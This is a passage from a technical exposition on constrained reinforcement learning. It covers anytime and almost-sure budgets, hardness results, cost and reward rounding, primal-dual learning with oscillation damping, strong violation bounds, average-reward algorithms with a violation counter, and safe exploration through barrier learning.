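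The recursion depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the minimal budget of the short route would still be 2 if the chance of sliding were one in a billion or 50%. This makes minimal budgets comparatively easy to learn from samples.

Minimal budgets do not depend on *B*, so one calculation covers every budget that the designer might consider. They also shrink the search for a good policy, because the designer can delete every pair of state and budget in which no action is safe. Dynamic programming then finds the best policy among the remaining pairs:

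$$V(s,k)=\max_{a:\,k_*(s,a)\le k}\Big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',\,k-d)\big]\Big),$$

where *d* is the damage that actually occurs. Probabilities matter again here, because the agent maximises its expected reward. For the left–right example, this gives *V* = 0 with no budget left and one more for each unit that remains, so *V* = 5 at the start.

### Anytime constraints

Damage often comes in amounts other than one unit. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, allow any costs, including negative ones, in runs of a fixed number of steps *H*. Their *anytime constraint* requires the total cost so far to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one:

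$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t\le B\ \text{ for every } h\le H\right)=1 .$$

If costs are never negative, the total is highest at the end, so keeping the running total within budget at every step is the same as meeting an almost-sure budget on the final total. The two constraints differ when the agent can recover some of its budget. For a car, the cost is fuel burned, the budget is the tank's capacity, and refuelling has a negative cost. Suppose a car starts with a full 40-litre tank, and its plan is to burn 50 litres before the first station and take on 30 there. The final total is 20 litres, which is within budget, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

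McMahan and Zhu show that a policy can lose almost all of the achievable reward by ignoring the costs so far. Suppose a driver has €10 in cash. The first road is free or costs €10, with equal probability, and the driver can then pay €10 for a shortcut worth a reward *x*. A driver who remembers the first toll takes the shortcut whenever the first road was free, and earns *x*/2 on average. A driver who doesn't remember it can never take the shortcut, because the cash may already be spent, and so loses the whole *x*/2, however large *x* is.

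A policy that meets only an expected limit of €10 could take the shortcut half the time regardless of the first toll. A quarter of all runs would then cost €20. If the expected limit is lowered until no run can cost €20, the policy never takes the shortcut.

The solution is again to enlarge the state, this time by adding the cost so far. McMahan and Zhu list the possible totals forwards from zero, applying every action that cannot exceed the budget at the next step and recording each total that may result. From some of the recorded states, no policy can guarantee staying within budget. For example, if the warehouse robot has a budget of 1, the short route cannot exceed it immediately, so the list includes being in the ditch with one unit of damage. The only way out of the ditch might do a second unit. A backward pass therefore gives this state a value of minus infinity. The short route leads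 there with positive probability, so its value is also minus infinity, and the robot takes the gravel track.

The resulting policy never needs to randomise. In any randomised policy that complies, each random choice can be replaced with whichever of its possible actions has the highest expected reward. This creates no new runs, so every run stays within budget, and the expected reward is at least as high. Under an expected constraint, the same replacement could fail, because the action with the highest reward may raise the mean cost. This is why the courier firm had to randomise to use up its daily allowance.

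### How many totals there can be

The amount of computation grows with the number of different cost totals the agent might have accumulated, which McMahan and Zhu call the *cost diversity*. Unit damage keeps this number small. If costs come in whole cents and the budget is €100, there are at most 10,001 totals between zero and the budget, however long the run is.

Unless costs are multiples of a coarse unit, the number of possible total costs can double at every step. If the agent can add either 0 or 1 to its total cost at the first step, 0 or 2 at the second, 0 or 4 at the third and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total, so there are more than a billion possible totals after 30 steps. In McMahan and Zhu's tests with random costs between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for a model with only one state, two actions and 15 steps.

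For any fixed number of constraints, the exact method provably runs in polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows no faster than the logarithm of the model's size. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so in that sense the method is always efficient in practice. However, it can still be far too slow when the costs have many digits or there are many constraints.

### Why exact solutions are hard

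Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, because the knapsack problem is a special case. In that problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that a rucksack can carry. Let the agent consider one item at each step and either take it or leave it. Taking an item earns its value and uses up budget equal to its weight, and the total budget is the weight that the rucksack can hold. A policy then complies if the items it takes fit in the rucksack, and an optimal policy takes the most valuable set that fits.

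The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so solving the constrained model exactly is NP-hard too. This model has only one state, two actions and no randomness except what the agent adds, so the difficulty comes entirely from the costs.

With a single budget, it is still easy to find a policy that complies if one exists. A designer can work backwards to find the lowest worst-case cost, as for minimal budgets. It is harder to find a policy that also uses the budget well.

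With two budgets, even finding a policy that complies is NP-hard. Suppose a dispatcher has jobs that take 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 hours and must assign each, as it comes in, to one of two drivers, who may each work at most 15 hours. The jobs total 30 hours, so the dispatcher must give each driver exactly 15, for example the first two jobs to one and the rest to the other. Such a split is easy to find for five small numbers, but deciding whether one exists for a long list of large numbers is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

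Accepting a slightly lower reward, a common way around hard problems, does not avoid this difficulty. A policy with a guaranteed share of the best reward must still comply with both budgets, and finding any policy that does so is already NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu conclude that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a meaningful approximation of the best reward while strictly meeting two or more constraints.

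Under an expected constraint, the dispatcher's problem is trivial because tossing a fair coin for each job gives both drivers a mean of 15 hours. Random choices can divide the expected hours as finely as necessary, although one driver may still end up with all 30.

### Rounding the costs

McMahan and Zhu give a fast method for designers who can tolerate a small overspend. It rounds each cost down to a multiple of some small unit and solves the model with the rounded costs. With *H* steps and a unit of ε/*H*, rounding lowers the cost of each step by less than ε/*H*. The rounded total stays within budget on every run, so the true total exceeds the budget by at most ε.

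The reward is at least as high as the best possible reward under the true budget. Rounding costs down never raises a run's total cost, so every policy that meets the true budget also meets it under the rounded costs, and the method can still choose it.

For example, suppose a run has three steps, the budget is 10 and ε is 0.3, so the unit is 0.1. At each step, the agent can take an action with cost 3.34 and reward 1. The cost rounds down to 3.3, so the rounded total for three actions is 9.9 and the method allows all three. The true total is 10.02, which is 0.02 over budget. To stay within the budget, the agent could take the action only twice.

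With 100 steps, costs between €0 and €1 per step, and a permitted overspend of €1, the rounding unit is one cent and there are about 10,000 rounded totals. Each further constraint of this kind multiplies the number of combinations by about 10,000, so two budgets give about 100 million. The method therefore runs in polynomial time only for a fixed number of constraints.

Approximation also requires a limit on the largest single cost, relative either to the size of the model or to the budget. If costs are never negative, this requirement is easily met, because an action that might cost more than the whole budget is never permitted. If negative costs can offset huge later ones, even the approximate problem is NP-hard.

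A designer who cannot accept any overspend can run the same method with a budget of *B* − ε. The true total then stays within *B*, but the reward may be much lower. Suppose each purchase in the example costs 3.3. Three purchases cost 9.9 and fit the true budget of 10, but with the method's budget reduced to 9.7, the agent makes only two. In the worst case, a single purchase costs the whole budget, and even the slightest reduction makes the agent lose its entire reward.

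McMahan and Zhu tested both versions on random knapsack models with 10 to 50 steps and a permitted overspend of 10%. The first version earns at least the best possible reward and the second earns at most that, so both are close to it when the gap between their rewards is small. The gap was small even in the worst of ten trials for each setting. The first version took about two seconds with 100 steps.

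These models come from the family used to prove the problem hard, but that proof is about the worst cases in the family, and randomly chosen cases can be much easier. The models also have only one state and no random transitions, so the tests give little evidence of how much reward a reduced budget would lose in a more realistic model.

### Rounding the rewards instead

For a single budget, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method that never exceeds the budget and loses at most ε of the best expected reward. It covers almost-sure and anytime constraints, as well as expected constraints when the policy must be deterministic.

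The method turns the problem around. Instead of maximising reward within a budget, it finds the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given expected reward. The agent's state now includes a *value demand* *v*, which is the expected reward that it still has to earn. When it takes an action, it also sets a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, so that

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v .$$

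Suppose the agent must earn an expected reward of 5, and its action earns nothing now but leads to one of two states with equal probability. It could demand 5 in both states, or 10 in one and 0 in the other. If earning reward incurs little cost in the first state and a lot in the second, the uneven split has a lower worst-case cost. After solving the model for every demand, the designer picks the largest one whose worst-case cost fits the budget.

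Rounding now applies to the demands and leaves the costs exact, so a rounding error can reduce the reward but cannot put a run over budget. The number of ways to set the demands grows exponentially with the number of next states, and choosing among them is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan therefore considers the next states one at a time and rounds the running total after each.

The guarantee holds only if rewards are not extremely large compared with the size of the model. If no reward is negative, a version that loses at most a fixed percentage of the best reward can handle much larger rewards. The bound on the running time is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the bound by 128. For long runs, the result is therefore better evidence that no fundamental barrier exists than that the calculation will be quick.

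### Several agents and mixed constraints

Multiple budgets also make the problem hard when several agents share an environment and each has its own budget. McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, looks for an equilibrium, meaning a joint policy that keeps all agents within budget and under which no agent can gain by changing its own policy in a way that also complies. Even finding a joint policy that complies is NP-hard, including in two-player zero-sum games. Each agent's safe actions can also depend on what the others do, so the agents cannot work out their limits separately.

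McMahan uses a tree of choices and outcomes to find the joint policies that comply. A situation is safe if at least one joint action is safe, and a joint action is safe if all its possible outcomes are. These two conditions correspond to the minimum over actions and the maximum over outcomes in the minimal-budget recursion. If single costs are not too large compared with the budgets, rounding then gives an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, though agents may slightly overspend.

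Designers may also need to combine different types of constraint. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treats expected budgets, almost-sure budgets and chance constraints within one framework. The starting point is that the expected cost and the worst-case cost of a policy follow almost the same recursion. If the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, they are

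$$\begin{aligned}C^{\text{mean}}(s)&=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,C^{\text{mean}}(s'),\\ C^{\text{worst}}(s)&=c(s,a)+\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}C^{\text{worst}}(s').\end{aligned}$$

For the short route in the warehouse, the first recursion gives 0.015 and the second gives 2. The first recursion can also handle a chance constraint if the state includes the cost so far and each run that ends over budget incurs a cost of 1.

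The agent carries an artificial budget for the rest of the run and uses it to set a budget for each possible next state. Under an expected constraint, it can give one state more by giving another less. If one state has probability 0.1 and another has probability 0.9, the agent can raise the first state's budget by 9 by cutting the second's by only 1. Under an almost-sure constraint, every next state can have the whole remaining budget. Tracking past costs is therefore enough for an almost-sure budget, whereas a deterministic policy under an expected budget also has to account for what other branches may spend.

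With rounding, the method finds a policy in polynomial time for any fixed number of constraints. The policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the constraints exactly, but it may violate each constraint by up to ε. For a chance constraint, the probability of exceeding *B* + ε is at most δ + ε. If δ is 0.01, ε must be much smaller than 0.01 to be useful, which makes the calculation slower.

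This was the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints, which researchers had introduced for these models more than a decade earlier. It was also the first for mixtures of constraint types, such as the autopilot's limits on fuel and touchdown. If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time algorithm must allow some slack, because finding a policy that meets even one chance constraint exactly is NP-hard.

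## Learning under an expected average constraint

The linear program requires the transition probabilities. A learner that does not know them has to try actions, see where they lead and adjust its policy. Its mistakes lose reward and incur cost. Most methods adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on cost, at the same time as the policy.

### Regret and violation

Two running totals measure how well a learner does. If $J^*$ is the best long-run average reward within the limit *b*, then after *T* steps

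$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^*-r(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-b\big).$$

Regret is the reward lost compared with an optimal compliant policy. Violation is the cost above the allowance, and cost below the allowance counts as negative violation. If neither total grows as fast as *T*, the learner's average reward ends up no worse than $J^*$ and its average cost no higher than *b*.

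After a million steps, a total violation of √*T* averages 0.001 per step, a violation of $T^{2/3}$ averages 0.01, and a violation of $T^{5/6}$ averages 0.1. Published rates leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the actual figures can be much higher. Apart from logarithmic factors, √*T* is the best possible rate for regret in general.

### Adjusting the price

The fast–slow machine has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 in fast mode, and a reward of 4 and a cost of 0.2 in slow mode. With a limit of 0.5, the two modes tie at a price of 7.5. A *primal-dual* method looks for this price and the right mix of modes together, by repeating three steps:

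1. Improve the policy for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, where λ is the current price.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost *C*.
3. Replace λ with $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(C-b))$, where η is a small step size. The price rises after overspending and falls after underspending.

Suppose that η is 1, the price starts at zero, and the learner always picks the better mode at the current price. It runs the machine fast for 15 steps, and each step raises the price by 0.5, until it reaches 7.5. After that, fast steps still raise the price by 0.5, and slow steps lower it by 0.3. The price can stay near 7.5 only if the machine runs fast on three of every eight steps, which is the optimal fraction, 0.375.

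Each update raises the price by at least η times the latest excess, so the total violation is at most the current price divided by η. For the machine, this is about 7.5, the excess from the first 15 steps, which the learner never offsets later. A proof that the price stays bounded therefore also bounds the violation.

### Why the policy oscillates

In this example the average over time is right, but the policy at any moment is either "always fast" or "always slow". A designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one of these two, not the right mix.

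Changing the policy gradually does not solve the problem. When the price reaches 7.5 on its way up, the machine still runs fast most of the time, so it exceeds the limit and the price keeps rising. By the time the fast share has dropped to 37.5%, the price is well above 7.5 and pushes the share down further. The same delay occurs on the way back. With very small updates, the fast share and the price circle around 37.5% and 7.5 without ever getting closer.

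Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed these oscillations in a small random model whose constraint conflicted with its reward. A larger learning rate made the policies oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller.

The usual guarantees for primal-dual methods avoid the problem because they apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. In the machine example, the mixture picks "always fast" with probability 0.375. Like the coin policy in the factory, it meets the expected constraint, but three runs in eight have an average cost of 1.

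Müller and colleagues dampen the oscillations with two extra terms, both of size τ. The first is a bonus for *entropy*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. With τ = 0.1, the best policy for the machine runs fast 69% of the time at a price of 7.4 and 31% at 7.6, instead of 100% and 0%. The second term shrinks the price slightly at every update, so the price settles only where the excess cost equals τ times the price. With τ = 0.001, the machine's average cost would settle at about 0.5075. A smaller τ reduces this excess but dampens the oscillations more slowly.

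Because of this trade-off, the guarantees for the final policy require many updates. Müller and colleagues' bound on the number of updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 1,024. The bound for Lu and colleagues' method, which applies to discounted problems, grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error multiplies it by about 11. If their method updates the policy more times between changes to the Lagrange multiplier, the exponent approaches 2 and the factor approaches 4.

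### Violations that cancel

Suppose the machine works in episodes of 100 steps, and the learner alternates between three fast episodes and five slow ones. The optimal policy earns 625 per episode, and the cost allowance is 50.

| | Reward compared with 625 | Cost compared with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Each fast episode | +375 | +50 |
| Each slow episode | −225 | −30 |
| Total over eight episodes | 0 | 0 |
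| Shortfalls or excesses only | 1,125 | 150 |

Regret and violation are both zero, although the learner breaks the limit in three episodes out of eight and never improves. To expose this, researchers use *strong* regret and violation, which add up only the shortfalls and the excesses. With $C_k$ as the expected cost of the policy in episode *k* and *B* as the allowance per episode, strong violation after *K* episodes is

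$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(C_k-B,\,0).$$

The signed total is enough when later savings can offset an earlier excess, as with an electricity bill. It is not enough in Müller and colleagues' example, where a vehicle hits a wall in one episode and driving too cautiously in the next does not make up for the crash.

A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total excess over a million episodes is at most 1,000, no more than 10,000 of them can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound of 1,000 on the signed total would allow half of all episodes to do so.

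In 2020, a method based on linear programming achieved strong regret and violation of order √*K*, but it was slow. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) matched this rate with a price-based method that also needed a lot of computation. The 2024 method with the entropy bonus was the first efficient primal-dual method with a guarantee of this kind, but its rate is $K^{0.93}$. Over a million episodes, this rate guarantees an average excess of at most about 0.38 times a constant, compared with 0.001 times a constant at the rate √*K*.

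Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, efficiently achieved strong regret and violation of order √*K* by switching the Lagrange multiplier between two values. The multiplier is zero when an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and otherwise a fixed value high enough that no policy could gain by breaking the limit. To set that value, the learner must know how far below the limit the safest policy's cost is. The guarantee does not show that the final policy converges.

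*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines the damping terms with a safety margin. The learner aims below the limit at first and relaxes the margin as it gathers data. If the margin shrinks no faster than the learner's error, the excesses over the limit add up to a nearly constant total, however many episodes are run. The tradeoff is that the bound on strong regret grows as $K^{5/6}$. The method also has a guarantee for the final policy.

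### Learning without any violation

A learner has to try an action to find out that it is costly, so it needs some prior knowledge to avoid all violations. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly within the limit.

The learner repeats this policy until it has enough data. Then, among the policies whose *pessimistic* cost (the estimated cost plus an allowance for error) is within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest *optimistic* reward (the estimated reward plus an allowance for error). Optimism about rewards leads the learner to explore. Pessimism about costs ensures that, with high probability, every policy it uses complies. Regret still grows only as √*K*. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the starting policy's margin below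 the limit. If the limit is 50, the bound is ten times as high for a starting policy that costs 49 as for one that costs 40.

If the learner knows the size of the margin but not a policy that achieves it, it can use a primal-dual method that tightens the limit at first. Liu and colleagues prove that the total violation then stays below a constant, but this total is signed, so later savings may offset early excesses. Even the zero-violation result applies only to the expected cost of each policy, so single episodes can still exceed the limit by chance.

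### Rates for a run that never restarts

In all of these episodic results, the model returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps. A courier van or a power station has no such reset, so the effects of a mistake carry over. How fast a learner can improve then depends on how the states connect.

In an ergodic model, every policy keeps visiting every state, so the learner collects data about the whole model. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) uses this to obtain regret of order √*T* with constant constraint violation. In a weakly communicating model, the learner may have to choose actions specifically to reach a state. Aggarwal and colleagues describe weak communication as the key condition for efficient guarantees, so such models are close to the most general case in which learning is possible.

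*Regret Guarantees for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Long-Term Average Constraints* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2022) uses *posterior sampling*. The learner draws transition probabilities that fit its data, solves the linear program for them, and follows the resulting policy until its data on some state-action pair has doubled. If no policy meets the limit in the sampled model, the learner ignores the limit until the next draw. The bound still holds because the method assumes that some policy meets the limit with a margin.

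*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) compares the known rates, including those for Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy's (2024) posterior-sampling method for communicating models and Satheesh and Aggarwal's (2026) policy-gradient method for unichain models.

| Model | Regret | Violation | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | √*T* | Constant | Finite model | Chen and colleagues |
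| Ergodic | √*T* | √*T* | Average over a prior on models | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Unichain | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | In expectation; every policy settles quickly | *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* |
| Unichain | √*T* | √*T* | In expectation; approximation errors come on top | Satheesh and Aggarwal |
| Communicating | √*T* | √*T* | Average over a prior on models | Provodin and colleagues |
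| Weakly communicating | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | An optimal stationary policy exists | Chen and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| Weakly communicating | √*T* | √*T* | As above, but no efficient way to compute the policy is known | Chen and colleagues |
| Weakly communicating | √*T* | √*T* | As above, but efficient; known costs and margin | Yu, Bae and Lee |

The rates are not directly comparable. The approximation errors in Satheesh and Aggarwal's result can grow in proportion to *T*, and their violation measure adds up the policies' average costs, which may differ from the costs incurred during the run. Yu, Bae and Lee also list methods with "zero" violation for ergodic models. For one of them, this means that the expected signed total is at most zero once *T* is large enough, so individual steps may still be unsafe.

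The condition that an optimal stationary policy exists is unnecessary in finite unconstrained problems, because they always have one. The condition rules out, for example, the factory that pays 1 for each reopening.

### A counter in place of a changing price

A changing Lagrange multiplier causes extra difficulty in a run without resets. Methods for weakly communicating models often split time into blocks of *H* steps and plan for one block at a time. Each block loses a roughly constant amount because its plan ignores what comes afterwards, so the total loss over *T* steps is about *T*/*H*. But if the multiplier changes only once per block, the error from a wrong multiplier grows as √(*HT*). Longer blocks reduce the planning loss but increase the multiplier error. Both are about $T^{2/3}$ when *H* is about $T^{1/3}$. Yu and colleagues achieved this rate with a primal-dual method.

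Yu, Bae and Lee's algorithm replaces the price with a counter of accumulated violation, $z_t$, and adds it to the state. The counter starts at zero and changes by $c-b$ at each step, rounded to a multiple of 1/√*T*. Sauté RL also adds a safety budget to the state, but it penalises overspending without limit. Here the penalty comes from a *Huber potential*, a function that is zero for negative numbers, curves upwards at first and then continues as a straight line:

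$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0, & z\le 0,\\ \Lambda z^2/(2W), & 0<z\le W,\\ \Lambda(z-W/2), & z>W.\end{cases}$$

At each step, the learner receives the *reshaped reward*

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

Overspending raises the potential and so reduces the reward, while underspending after an excess earns a bonus. The slope of the potential acts as a Lagrange multiplier and rises in proportion to the counter until it reaches Λ, much as the multiplier in a primal-dual method rises with accumulated overspending. However, the reshaped reward is a fixed function of the larger state, so the learner can plan for how its own actions will change the multiplier.

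When the reshaped rewards are added up, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. Since Φ(0) = 0, the sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)-\Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

The learner therefore maximises its total reward minus a penalty on the final violation. The Huber potential suits this because its slope never exceeds Λ. With a quadratic potential, a large counter could make the reward or penalty for a single step very large.

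Dividing the machine's rewards by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, as the algorithm requires, and lowers the tie price to 0.75. Slow mode stays under the limit by γ = 0.3. The algorithm sets Λ = 2/γ, about 6.67, and *W* = √*T*. With *T* = 10,000, the slope reaches 0.75 when the counter is at about 11. Another fast step is worth more than its penalty only while the counter is below that level. Once the learner knows the transitions, it therefore ends each block with a counter near 11, and its average cost after 10,000 steps is about 0.001 over the limit. The algorithm allows this excess by design, but setting a slightly lower limit can offset it.

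The rest of the algorithm resembles methods for unconstrained problems. The learner estimates transition probabilities from its data and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. It then plans backwards through a block of √*T* steps and follows the plan. It also caps the differences between the estimated values of states with the same counter, because an estimate over a long block could otherwise be far too high. The learner knows exactly how each action changes the counter, so it can reuse data from a state-action pair at every value of the counter.

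### How the counter bounds both totals

The proof first shows that, in the larger model, the learner's total reshaped reward falls short of the benchmark by an amount of order √*T*. Because of the cancelling potentials, it follows that

$$\text{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\ \lesssim\ \sqrt T ,$$

where the sign ≲ leaves out constants and logarithms. The potential is never negative, so the bound on regret follows at once.

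Bounding the violation is harder, because a learner can violate the constraint to collect more reward than the best compliant policy, which makes its regret negative. The optimal price λ* limits this gain, so regret is at least −λ* times the violation, up to an error of order √*T*. This step uses *strong duality*, meaning that the lowest upper bound from any price equals the best compliant policy's reward. Yu and colleagues had proved strong duality for weakly communicating models a few months earlier.

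Strong duality also bounds the multiplier λ*. At λ*, a policy with a margin of γ has a combined value of at least λ*γ, and the best combined value is at most 1, so λ* is at most 1/γ. For large violations, the potential has slope 2/γ, which is at least 1/γ more than the learner can gain per unit of violation. The bound therefore rules out a violation much larger than √*T*.

The result assumes a finite, weakly communicating model with an optimal stationary policy whose average reward and cost do not depend on the starting state. The learner must be given all rewards and costs, the number of steps *T*, the *bias spans* of the optimal policy, and a margin γ by which some policy stays under the limit, though not that policy itself. A bias span is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the total reward or cost in the long run. For the courier van, the span of the combined reward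 at the optimal price is 150 parcels, the difference in value between a sound van and a worn one.

The algorithm is efficient in that it runs in polynomial time, but it can still be slow. With 10,000 steps, the counter has about four million possible values, and doubling *T* multiplies the computation by almost six. Yu, Bae and Lee tested it on a small model in ten runs of 32,000 steps. Its regret and violation both grew more slowly than *T* and were lower than those of Yu and colleagues' primal-dual method. Chen and colleagues' efficient method earned more than the best compliant policy, but its violation grew in proportion to *T*.

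### What the bound gives a single run

This result defines the violation using the sum of the costs that a run actually incurs, so the bound applies to each run separately. It holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ, where the designer chooses δ. If the bound is 20√*T*, for example, the average cost of a million-step run is at most 0.02 over the limit. For an algorithm set up for 100 million steps, the average cost is at most 0.002 over the limit.

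This is close to what the sample-path average constraint requires, but it does not hold with probability one. Up to a fraction 3δ of runs may break the bound, and the guarantee covers only the first *T* steps. However, a very small δ loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on δ only through a logarithm. In a model with ten states and two actions, reducing δ from 1% to one in a million raises the exploration bonus by about 17% over a million steps.

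Long stretches above the limit are still possible. A total violation of 20,000 would allow the machine to run fast for 40,000 steps in a row, or longer if its average cost had been below the limit beforehand.

### Learning from a simulator

If the learner can train in a simulator, violating the constraint during training does no harm, so the main concern is how many samples the learner needs. Theoretical work usually assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner chooses.

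For weakly communicating models without constraints, about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to come within ε of the best average reward. *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and *H* now stands for the span of the optimal bias function. With 1,000 states, ten actions, a span of 20 and an error of 0.01, this is two billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends this type of analysis to constrained problems, with sample requirements close to the worst-case minimum for any method. The number of samples needed depends on the bias span, how runs behave before they settle, and the margin by which a policy can meet the limit. The margin matters because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make a policy appear compliant when it is not. If the safest policy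 stays only 0.001 under the limit, the learner has to estimate costs very accurately to tell whether any policy complies.

### Deep learning and the problem with discounting

These guarantees mostly apply to models small enough to list every state. For larger problems, researchers represent the policy with a neural network, and most of their methods use discounted totals. A policy can meet a limit on discounted cost yet permanently exceed the limit on long-run average cost.

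Suppose a policy goes through 500 harmless steps and then incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever. Its long-run average cost is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − 0.99 to put it on the same scale, is

$$(1-0.99)\sum_{t=500}^{\infty}0.99^t=0.99^{500}\approx 0.007 .$$

The policy therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.01. The same limit can also rule out a policy whose long-run average cost is zero. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 for the first 500 steps and nothing afterwards has a discounted cost of 0.993. A discount factor of 0.9999 raises the first policy's discounted cost to 0.95, but costs that start after 50,000 steps would again add almost nothing to the discounted cost.

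ATRPO, the method Zhang and Ross developed for average rewards, avoids discounting. It is a *trust-region* method, which limits how much the policy can change in one update because data from the old policy provide little information about a very different one. ATRPO does not include cost constraints, but a designer can add one by penalizing cost.

*ACPO* (2023), by Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, instead builds the limit on average cost into each update. It searches for a better policy among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated average cost within the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ACPO as the first practical policy-optimisation method for average-reward problems with constraints.

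In Agnihotri, Jain and Luo's experiments, ACPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simple Gather task. It broke the limit more often in the larger Grid and Bottleneck tasks, though it still did better overall than the other methods. Adding a penalty on cost to ATRPO and to PPO, a similar method, gave unsatisfactory results. ACPO therefore meets the limit only approximately, even in simulation, so a designer who uses it still has to test the final policy.

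## Learning under a probability-one constraint

To meet an almost-sure budget, a learner has to identify every possible transition, including rare ones, but it doesn't need accurate probabilities. This is difficult because a learner usually discovers a harmful transition by incurring the harm.

### Finding every possible transition

Castellano and colleagues assume that the learner has a generative model. It draws *N* samples of each state-action pair, treats a transition as possible if it has appeared at least once, and then computes the minimal budgets, the smallest budgets with which each action is safe. Let |*S*| and |*A*| be the numbers of states and actions, and let μ be the smallest nonzero transition probability. The learner finds every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ if

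$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mu}\,\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

The proof uses a union bound over the transitions that sampling could miss. A transition with probability at least μ fails to appear in *N* samples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\mu N}$. There are at most 2|*S*|²|*A*| transitions, because each of the |*S*||*A*| state-action pairs can lead to |*S*| states, with or without damage. The probability of missing any of them is therefore at most $2|S|^2|A|\,e^{-\mu N}$, which is at most δ when *N* satisfies the bound.

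With 100 states, four actions and μ = δ = 0.01, the learner needs about 1,600 samples per pair, or 640,000 in all. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, it needs about 16 million per pair. The confidence level matters much less, since reducing δ from 1% to one in a million raises *N* by 58%.

Castellano and colleagues point out that learning a nearly optimal policy usually takes more data than finding the possible transitions. Getting within ε of the best discounted reward takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000, compared with 1/μ = 100 when μ is 0.01. But when μ is one in a million, 1/μ is a million, and finding the possible transitions needs more data.

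The learner also has to be given a lower bound on μ, because it can't distinguish a transition that hasn't appeared yet from one that cannot occur. Since the minimal budget is calculated from the worst outcome the learner has seen, missing a transition can only make the estimate too low, which is unsafe. In the warehouse example, a learner that samples the short route 300 times has a 5% chance of never seeing the one-in-100 slide into the ditch. It would then estimate the route's minimal budget as 0 instead of 2, and the robot would take the route with no budget left.

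Without a simulator, a real robot would have to slide into the ditch to learn what can happen there.

### A separate damage signal

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, consider an agent that has no simulator and learns by acting. No damage is permitted, and any damage ends the episode. After each step, the agent receives a damage signal *d*, which is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise, in addition to the reward. It keeps a safety value *B*(*s*, *a*) for each state-action pair, starting at zero, and updates it by the rule

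$$B(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ B(s,a)+\log(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

In *barrier learning*, a harmless step to a state that still has a permitted action adds the logarithm of 1, which is zero, so the value doesn't change. A single observation of damage adds the logarithm of 0, which counts as minus infinity. The value then stays at minus infinity permanently, and the agent deletes that action from its options in that state.

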